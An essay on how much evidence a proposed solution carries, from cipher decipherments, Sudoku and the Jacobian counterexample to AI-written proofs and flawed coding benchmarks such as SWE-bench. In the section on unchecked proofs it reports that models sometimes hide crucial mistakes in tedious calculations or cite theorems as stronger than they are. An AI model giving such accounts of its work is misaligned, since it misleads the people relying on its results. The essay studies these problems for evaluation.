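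A program that searched public records could easily find a man in such a list who was the right age and had lived in California. He would look like a good suspect, but the program would have found someone like him no matter who the killer was.

The same match would be stronger evidence if the police had suspected a man for other reasons before anyone compared his name with the cipher. A single innocent person's 13-letter name would have only about one chance in 700,000 of fitting the cipher exactly. Each further suspect, spelling or form of the name that someone tries weakens the evidence. An investigator who reports a match therefore needs to say how many names they tested and whether the person was a suspect before the match.

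### The last passage of Kryptos

Kryptos is a sculpture by Jim Sanborn at CIA headquarters in Virginia. Codebreakers have solved three of its four encrypted passages. Jaff named the fourth, known as K4, as an example of the problems he wanted Fable to avoid, because he thought it might be too hard and convoluted for current models.

K4 has 97 letters, which is long enough to confirm many kinds of solution. At 3.2 bits a letter, the message would have about 310 bits of redundancy. Suppose someone solves it with a Vigenère key of ten shifts (47 bits) followed by a rearrangement of ten columns (22 bits). The full key has 69 bits, so the unicity distance is about 22 letters. If the other 75 letters also made sense, the solution would be self-certifying.

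However, nobody has established that Sanborn used a system of that kind, and a solver who doesn't know the system may invent one that allows too many choices. If the rules let the solver choose among ten alphabets for each letter, this adds 3.3 bits per letter, slightly more than the redundancy of English, so almost any message could fit. To judge such a solution, a reader needs a list of the solver's choices, including those tried and dropped.

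Sanborn has released 24 letters of the answer, EASTNORTHEAST and BERLINCLOCK, and their positions. If someone finds a key without using these letters and it produces them in the right places, the chance of coincidence is about one in 10^34. The letters are not evidence for a key that the solver built to produce them. The evidence must then come from the other 73 letters, which have about 234 bits of redundancy. A proposed answer that reads well only around the released words has almost no support.

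Unlike Urquhart, Sanborn has been able to check proposed answers against the original himself, as Schmeh did for the Playfair challenges. But when Sanborn rejects an answer, the solver can't be sure that the next plausible one will be any better.

### Readings of the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, is much longer than the Zodiac's short cipher. It has roughly 38,000 words, about 8,000 of them distinct. If it is a real text in some kind of code, it may well be long enough to confirm a solution.

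Even a code with a separate meaning for every word could be tested. If each of the 8,000 different words could have any of 10,000 meanings, the key would have about 106,000 bits. Using the earlier rough estimate of 6.5 bits of redundancy per English word, the whole manuscript would have 247,000 bits of redundancy, more than the key. If a translation gave each word one meaning and made sense from beginning to end, that would therefore be strong evidence that it was correct, though nobody could be sure of words that appear only once.

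A translation of a single page is much weaker evidence. Suppose a 200-word page has 150 distinct words. Choosing a meaning for each distinct word takes about 2,000 bits, but the page has only 1,300 bits of redundancy, so an AI system could write many fluent translations unrelated to the author's meaning. Extending one of these translations to the rest of the manuscript would be a good test, provided that each word kept the same meaning. If the system could instead choose among 100 meanings each time a word appeared, it would have 6.6 bits of freedom per word, slightly more than the 6.5 bits of redundancy per word, and even a translation of the whole book would be worthless as evidence.

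Most proposed readings are hard to judge for the simpler reason that other people can't repeat the method. This was a problem long before language models. On The Voynich Ninja, a forum about the manuscript, a user named Rafal asked where on the first page a claimant had found the words "1622 Alice At Land". The claimant took them to be a note of ownership by a woman named Alice Cooke, but would not publish where the words were or the method used to find them, which involved "proprietary image-layer separation and interpretive decoding techniques".

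The supposed note has only 11 letters and a date. Eleven letters of English have about 35 bits of redundancy. Someone who looks for faint marks on an old page can choose where to look, how to process the image and which marks to treat as letters. If those choices gave ten options for each letter, they would amount to 36 bits, enough to find some readable phrase by chance. The claimant may have had fewer options, but nobody else can count them without knowing the method.

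## Puzzles and mathematical constructions, where the rules decide

Any filled Sudoku grid that follows the rules is correct, so it can be checked exactly even if the puzzle has other solutions. A translation of the Voynich manuscript has to match what its author meant, so a second good translation would be a reason for doubt.

Most puzzles are also meant to have only one solution. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) treats this as part of what makes a Sudoku valid. Checking that a puzzle has only one solution is a different and much harder problem than checking a completed grid.

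### Looking for a second solution

In *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, Yato and Seta (2003) studied the Another Solution Problem, which is to find a different solution to a puzzle when given one solution. They proved that Sudoku is "ASP-complete", which means that having one solution generally doesn't help much in finding another.

*ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) defines a problem as ASP-complete if a program can quickly translate every search problem with quickly checkable answers into it, so that the solutions of the two problems match one for one. A fast way to find second solutions to Sudoku would therefore work for all those other problems too. Finding another solution remains NP-complete however many we already have. Nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow,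 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

These results apply to Sudoku grids of any size, and a computer can deal with an ordinary 9 × 9 puzzle almost instantly. But even at that size, a person can prove that a puzzle has two solutions by showing both, while someone who claims that it has only one usually has to rely on a program that has ruled out all the others.

Two solutions to a Sudoku puzzle can differ in as few as four cells. Suppose a column in one box of a finished grid has a 1 directly above a 2, and a column in another box has a 2 above a 1 in the same two rows. Swapping the 1s and 2s in those four cells breaks no rule. A puzzle that leaves the four cells blank therefore has at least two solutions, even if it gives the other 77 digits.

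This makes a count like Shannon's unreliable for Sudoku. There are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed grids. If a wrong grid matched each printed digit with probability one in nine, 25 digits, about as many as newspapers print, would leave only 0.009 wrong grids on average. But if the solution contains one rectangle of the kind just described, 25 randomly chosen cells will miss all four of its corners 22% of the time, and the puzzle will then have a second solution.

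No puzzle with fewer than 17 printed digits, or clues, has a unique solution. This is easy to see for seven clues, because at least two digits are missing, and swapping those two throughout a solution gives another. McGuire and colleagues knew of no proof without a computer even for eight clues. They ruled out 16 by searching every possible grid, counting grids as the same if they differed only in trivial ways, such as a rotation or a relabelling of the digits. That left about 5.5 billion grids. In each, their program found groups of cells like the rectangle above and looked for 16 clues that included at least one cell from every group.

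The search took about 800 processor-years. By contrast, one valid 17-clue puzzle proves that 17 clues can be enough, and people have collected nearly 50,000 such puzzles. That collection provides some independent evidence that 16 clues are too few. Adding any one of the 65 missing digits to a valid 16-clue puzzle would give a valid 17-clue puzzle, so the completed grid would contain at least 65 valid 17-clue puzzles. The most anyone had found in one grid was 29.

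A Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, and very few grids have a puzzle with so few. *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026) constructs a grid that needs 18. It also notes that finding the fewest clues to add to an ambiguous puzzle is even harder. The setter would have to check whether each choice of extra clues still allows a second solution.

### When a jigsaw has only one assembly

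Someone who only wants jigsaw pieces to interlock in a rectangle can accept any arrangement that does so. But most people want the original picture, and matching edges are only a partial test of that. They are weaker evidence when many other arrangements would also match.

Elchanan Mossel and Nathan Ross studied this question for puzzles without pictures. Their puzzle has n rows of n square pieces, and each edge where two pieces meet has one of q colours, chosen at random. The pieces fit together in many ways if there are few colours, but only in the original arrangement if there are enough. *A linear threshold for uniqueness of solutions to random jigsaw puzzles* (Martinsson, 2017) compares the problem to shotgun sequencing, in which biologists reconstruct a long strand of DNA from short random fragments.

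For large puzzles of n × n pieces with q edge colours, Mossel and Ross showed that there is almost certainly more than one solution if q is much smaller than n^(2/3), and almost certainly only one if q is much larger than n². For 100 × 100 pieces, those limits are about 22 and 10,000 colours, which leaves a wide gap. Bordenave, Feige and Mossel extended the model from coloured edges to jigsaw shapes. Nenadov, Pfister and Steger (2016), in *Unique reconstruction threshold for random jigsaw puzzles*, then narrowed the gap by proving that the solution is almost certainly not unique if q is much smaller than n, and that it is unique if q is at least n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Martinsson showed that the threshold is proportional to n.

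Shannon's way of counting gives a similar answer. If the pieces can't rotate, 10,000 of them have 10,000! arrangements. A wrong arrangement fits only if all 19,800 internal edges match, and each edge matches with probability 1/q. The expected number of wrong arrangements that fit falls to about one at 63 colours. If each piece can also face four ways, reaching that point takes about 127 colours. For larger puzzles, both figures grow in proportion to n.

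The estimate is rough because a wrong arrangement may differ from the right one in only two pieces. With 63 colours, we would expect about three pairs of pieces to have the same colours on all four sides. Swapping such a pair leaves every edge matched but puts both pieces in the wrong places. Martinsson therefore distinguishes strict uniqueness, where solutions may differ only by a rotation of the whole puzzle, from a looser kind that treats sufficiently similar solutions as the same. A printed picture would usually reveal the swap, unless the two pieces looked alike.

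### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Many questions in mathematics are more like Sudoku than a jigsaw, because any object with the required properties will do. A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

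In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, set out the check in full. One part shows that different inputs give the same output. The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term containing x or y disappears. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

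- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

No map can reverse this one, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output, but two are enough.)

The other part is the determinant. We work out how fast each of f₁, f₂ and f₃ changes with x, y and z, and arrange the nine results in a square. Where x = 0, the square is simple:

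| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 7y³ + 3yz | 8y | 1 |
| f₂ | 12y² + 3z | 1 | 0 |
| f₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Its determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. For other values of x the calculation is longer, but every term except the −2 cancels. Computer algebra software can confirm this immediately.

Any mistake in copying the map would probably show up at once. For example, if the last minus sign in f₃ were a plus, f₃ would equal 13 instead of 0 at the second point.

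The map was much harder to find than to check. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) points out that a determinant built from polynomials of degree seven could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, while a polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

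### Other counterexamples would have done as well

More counterexamples quickly followed the first. Multiplying f₁ by −1/2 gives one with a determinant of 1. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Gallagher described an infinite family. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) constructed more, including examples in four and five dimensions that are not just Alpöge's or Gallagher's with extra variables added.

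If a ciphertext had infinitely many good readings, we couldn't know which one the sender wrote. But the conjecture covers every map of a certain kind, so a single counterexample disproves it, and finding more doesn't weaken the disproof. These counterexamples don't settle the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

We also don't need to know how Alpöge and Fable found the map. With a decipherment, the number of rules a solver tried affects how much we should trust the result. Here, even if Fable had tried a billion maps, the two points would still have the same output.

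Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, later showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found essentially the same map by hand. No output of a reversible polynomial map can be the product of two simpler polynomials, so he chose x(1 + xy + x²z) as one output to make the map irreversible from the start. He then looked for two other outputs that would keep the determinant constant. By making the simplest choice at each step, he reduced the problem to the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The solution, λ = −2/3, gives a map that becomes Alpöge's after a change of variables.

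He had the benefit of hindsight, because a former student had pointed out to him that the third output of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). This factorization gives readers a second way to see that the map is irreversible, without calculating its value at any point.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that people could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao gives a partial explanation. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split in three ways into a linear factor and a quadratic. After a change of variables, Alpöge's map multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic, so three points can have the same output. This explanation makes the result, which was already certain, easier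 to understand.

### When a construction has to work for every case

A construction is harder to verify if it has to work for infinitely many cases. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes one such problem, with m³ points, each labelled with three numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each increases a different one of these numbers by 1, going back to 0 after m − 1. The task is to find a way, for every m greater than 2, to divide the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

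Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour, on its 31st approach, the model found a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then tested the rule on every odd number up to 101, and it worked for all of them.

A computer can test the rule exactly for any one value of m by following the three trips and confirming that each visits every point. This only partially tests the claim that the rule works for all odd numbers, because a rule could pass 50 cases and fail the next.

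Knuth took all 11,502 possible round trips for m = 3 and extended each to larger odd numbers by a fixed recipe. Only 1,012 of them worked for m = 5, and 16 of those failed at m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd number. Within this family, testing up to m = 7 eliminates every candidate that doesn't work in general, but the tests alone couldn't have established that.

Knuth therefore wrote a proof. In the first trip, all m² points with the same i come one after another. Among the points with i = 0, he looked at those where i + j + k is a multiple of m, and found that k goes up by 2 from each to the next, wrapping round at m. These steps reach every value of k if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even. Similar arguments cover the other values of i and the other two trips.

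As with the Jacobian conjecture, the problem had more than one right answer. Knuth found that exactly 760 rules of the same general type work for all odd numbers. Claude had found one of them, and any of the others would also have solved the problem.

Even numbers needed a different rule. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to produce one and tested it on every even number from 8 to 200 and on some larger ones, up to a case with 8 billion points. These tests did not prove the rule, but GPT-5.4 Pro later wrote a 14-page proof that Knuth called "apparently flawless". The result for odd numbers is more certain because Kim Morrison translated Knuth's proof into Lean, where a computer could check it.

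### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Programs such as Lean and Isabelle check that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the program accepts the proof, readers don't have to follow the steps, but they still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because the program can't check whether these express what people meant.

Ramos and colleagues used Isabelle to check the Jacobian counterexample. Their definition of a suitable map requires the determinant to equal the same non-zero number at every point. If they had left out "non-zero", the map that sends every point to (0, 0, 0) would have counted as a counterexample. Isabelle would have accepted a correct proof of this, but the proof would not have answered Keller's question. Khaitan and colleagues found the same kind of omission in two of the problems they gave to ChatGPT.

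Some definitions can also be checked. Isabelle calculates the derivatives in this proof by manipulating symbols, so Ramos and colleagues also proved that the results agree with the usual derivatives from calculus, which leaves readers with one fewer definition to take on trust.

The Jacobian conjecture is short enough for most mathematicians to compare the formal statement with the original. This is harder for problems such as Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, a Millennium Prize problem that asks for a rigorous foundation for a theory used in particle physics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which the company described as part of the prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code.

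*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem excludes such a result unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. If the post is right, the Lean proof could be free of errors and still not solve even the existence part of the problem. To settle the dispute, someone has to compare the theorem with the official description, and running Lean again wouldn't help.

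A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, together with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and no program has verified the argument in the paper.

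### Proofs that only people can check

Without a formal version, a written proof has to convince a reader, which is a partial test because a wrong proof can look much like a right one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research-level problems, that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that AI models had together solved about eight of the ten, but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". He said that models sometimes hide a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, or cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

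On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Anyone who put the numbers into Alpöge's map would notice a wrong sign. In a long argument, a reader may notice one only by following the step where it occurs, and other papers can come to depend on the result in the meantime.

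Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. The withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the manuscripts, but the share containing errors was unknown because experts had hardly begun to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

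According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough. The number of failed attempts affects how much to trust a result, unless it has a faithful Lean proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model solves 400 of the 4,000 problems and that 5% of its 3,600 failed attempts look convincing enough to publish. Then 180 of the 580 published proofs would be wrong, nearly a third. Sutherland therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help mathematicians judge how much to trust a proof that nobody has yet checked.

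## Code, text and explanations, where many answers are acceptable

Lean can check a proof because someone has first stated precisely what it must prove. People who ask for a program or a report rarely define success so precisely. Many different programs would do the job, and the tests cover only part of what the person wants. They may reject a correct program because it works in a way the tester didn't foresee, or accept a wrong one because it behaves correctly in every case tested.

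### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and tests it on three lists. [5] should give 5, [4, 9] should give 9, and [1, 2, 3] should give 3. All six of these methods pass:

| Method | Right? | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the language's built-in maximum | Yes | |
| Sort the list and take the last number | Yes | |
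| Go through the list, keeping the largest number so far | Yes | |
| Take the last number without sorting | No | [3, 1] gives 1 |
| Keep the largest number so far, but start from 0 | No | [−2, −5] gives 0 |
| Return 5, 9 or 3 depending on the list's length | No | [7] gives 5 |

The three right methods share almost no code, so comparing a program with a model solution wouldn't identify them.

Adding tests helps only if some wrong method fails them. A method that takes the last number would pass a thousand more lists of positive numbers in rising order, whereas [3, 1] and [−2, −5] together expose all three wrong methods. With a cipher, each extra letter of English cuts the expected number of false fits by roughly the same factor, so the length of the text is a fair guide to the strength of the evidence, and a much better one than the number of tests is for code.

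Now suppose the programmer adds a test that requires the function to return "None" for an empty list. The request didn't mention empty lists, and Python's built-in maximum function raises an error when given one, so the test rejects a reasonable answer. The four tests together also accept a wrong answer, a function that returns the last number in a list and "None" if the list is empty.

### Tests that reject right answers

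Much of the evidence on real software comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers fixed the issue and should pass with the model's patch, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may require details that another good fix would lack.

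In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove problems with unfair tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many flaws remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked any flaw they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

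In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created but the issue never mentions. A working patch that gives the function any other name fails before the tests start. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. One fix in the algebra library SymPy had dealt with three separate issues, but the model was given only one of them and had to pass the tests for all three.

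OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 often failed. Flawed tests are probably more common among these, because a test that rejects right answers makes a problem harder to solve. The audit establishes only that 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, or 16%. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed, but that is the share of the audited problems alone. The true share for the benchmark may be higher than 16%, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, and a model can pass an unfair test by luck or because it has seen the answer.

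OpenAI found signs that some answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Passing a test that requires an arbitrary name may be better evidence of memorization than of skill.

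A smaller check in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found far fewer unfair rejections. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, looked at 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but that is still well below 59%. Part of the difference is probably because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while the maintainers judged particular patches, which may have had other faults too.

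OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In that audit, an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task.

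The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. These percentages are of the whole public set, so they don't have the selection problem of the first audit. They may be too low, because the reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks out of 731. They also include both kinds of error. Many tests were too strict, but in 9.4% of all tasks the engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main flaw.

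### Tests that accept wrong answers

SWE-bench has accepted wrong patches from the start. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual analysis of 251 patches generated by a GPT-4-based tool. The analysis found that 12.75% of the patches were wrong but had passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that one reason SWE-bench accepts incorrect patches is that it runs only the test files the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests on the passing patches of three tools, 7.8% failed.

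A language model then looked for tests on which a patch and the developers' own fix would give different results. It found one for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, SymPy had wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The tool's patch removed the error by skipping the check, so SymPy would also have accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

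A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They note that many issue descriptions are vague. If a description doesn't specify what the program should do, extra tests can't show which behaviour is right, so someone has to ask the people who wanted the change. From the clear cases, the researchers estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

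Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for wrong patches by having language models write extra tests for the code that each fix affects. The models also wrote subtly wrong versions of the developers' fixes, then added tests to catch the ones that had been missed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading systems (about 20%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

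One issue concerned how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches left this step out. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but they would fail if someone set the password as a number.

The figure of 20% is accurate only if the new tests rarely reject working patches. Yu and colleagues tried to ensure this by having a model loosen any test that depended on details of the developers' fix or rejected an equivalent fix. But the Django case shows that it can be hard to tell whether a rejected patch is wrong. As they summarise it, the issue doesn't mention numerical passwords, so readers could disagree about whether the missing step is a bug or an extra requirement.

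METR used the strictest standard, whether a maintainer would accept the patch into the project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 passing patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for their inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

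Maintainers rejected some of those patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and notes that newer models might do better.

### Stricter tests lose more right answers

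Many coding systems now write their own tests to choose among their own patches, so users are affected when those tests reject right patches or accept wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by having AI systems write tests for 619 tasks and running them on every patch in a collection of 27,749 right patches and 54,830 wrong ones.

The tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. Those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were more lenient, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the right ones. The formula p / (p + m) assumed that a right answer always passes, so here we have to multiply each group by its chance of passing:

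| Share of patches that are right before testing | Share right after passing GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | Share right after passing Claude Opus 4.8's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 75% |
| 10% | 33% | 25% |

These figures treat each average as if it applied to every task, and count every wrong patch that the tests didn't reject as accepted. A pass on the stricter tests is somewhat better evidence, but those tests reject half of the correct patches instead of a quarter. If correct patches are rare, most of the patches that pass either set of tests are wrong.

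In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a user listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also rejected a correct patch because it expected an error message when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. People often judge a test by whether it fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fix, and this test did both.

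GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any system, but its tests gave the right verdict on every patch, including the developers' own, for only 57 of the 619 tasks (9.2%). This standard is demanding because each task had over 130 patches on average, and Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that most systems found easy. The study judged whether a patch was right solely by whether it passed the official tests. The researchers first used a model and a manual review to exclude tasks with poor tests, but the audits of SWE-bench suggest that such reviews miss some.

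### Why more attempts can produce more false fits

A model can keep generating programs until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that the share of passing programs that are wrong can rise as the model makes more attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The model soon solves the easy ones, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Within a single task, the tenth program is no more likely to be wrong than the first, because the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts.

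As an invented example, suppose a solver has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Each attempt at an easy task has a 90% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being a false fit. Each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of being right and a 4% chance of being a false fit. The solver stops at the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing program | False fits among them | Share wrong |
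|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 10 | 88.0 | 7.3 | 8% |
| No limit | 100 | 16.9 | 17% |

The chance that a passing program is wrong is about 1% for an easy task and 80% for a hard one, however many attempts are made. But after ten attempts, a larger share of the passing programs comes from hard tasks.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false fit does. If a false fit does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the solver in this example should stop after two attempts. At the same ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. If a false fit is harmful enough, it can be better not to try at all.

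Many of the false fits examined had ordinary faults. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. False fits rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When agreement between answers is evidence

When no test is available, a solver can ask a model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues popularised this majority voting for language models in 2022. It works best when there are many possible wrong answers, because wrong answers then tend to differ.

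Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number, and a model gets it right 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 wrong numbers, all equally likely. In 40 attempts, the right number will appear about 12 times on average, and each wrong number less than once. Choosing the most common answer will therefore almost always give the right one, even though most of the attempts are wrong. If the same model were right 30% of the time on a yes/no question, the wrong answer would usually win, with about 28 of the 40 votes.

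Having more possible answers makes two solvers less likely to agree by chance, just as it makes a single solver less likely to guess correctly. Two solvers who both answer "yes" may have agreed by chance, but if both answer 48,271, there is probably a shared reason.

The attempts may share a mistake. Suppose the model still gets the number right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. That wrong answer wins the vote about 75% of the time with 40 attempts and about 99% with 400. A more decisive vote shows only that the model consistently tends to give the same answer. For example, a majority vote would have confirmed Gemini's wrong "no" about the Salar de Arizaro.

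Different models don't necessarily make independent mistakes. The 25 patches that failed to convert the Django password apparently came from the 30 systems that Yu and colleagues tested, each of which had one patch for the issue. If so, a vote among those systems would have favoured the mistake.

Stroebl and colleagues list two other limits of voting. If a question has many possible answers, the votes can spread thinly across them, so it may take many attempts for one answer to stand out. Voting also needs answers that we can compare. Two good essays will almost never have the same wording, so counting identical texts would give each essay one vote.

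Sometimes a solver can avoid this problem by comparing what the answers do. The three correct functions in the earlier example look different but return the same numbers, so we could run all the programs on new lists and group those whose outputs match. For an essay, we could ask each writer for a short conclusion and count the matching ones. But this tests only the conclusion, and essays that agree may use different arguments, some of them bad.

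### Model judges and scoring rubrics

For most open-ended work, someone has to read and judge the answer. Language models now do much of this judging, but they can score answers too generously, as they did with Qwen3-8B's mathematical answers, and a plausible explanation can inflate the score further.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro compared how AI agents and human engineers judged whether a task and its tests were fair. A researcher reviewed the agents' conclusions. The two groups mostly identified the same types of flaw, overlapping in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

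A reviewer has to think of a wrong answer that would pass a test to notice that the test checks too little. The agents may have been worse at this than the engineers, or the engineers may have been too quick to find fault. OpenAI takes the first view and describes its agents' labels as conservative. In either case, a model may judge an answer sound because it failed to think of what could be wrong with it.

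Human judgement is uneven too, as the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes shows. METR's maintainers also scored each patch from 0 to 100 for how close it was to being acceptable. The human fixes averaged about 90, and around 85% of them scored at least 80, so the maintainers apparently thought most of them were good work, even when they would have asked for changes. With patches scoring over 80 counted as passes, the AI models' pass rate was still about half their rate on the automatic tests.

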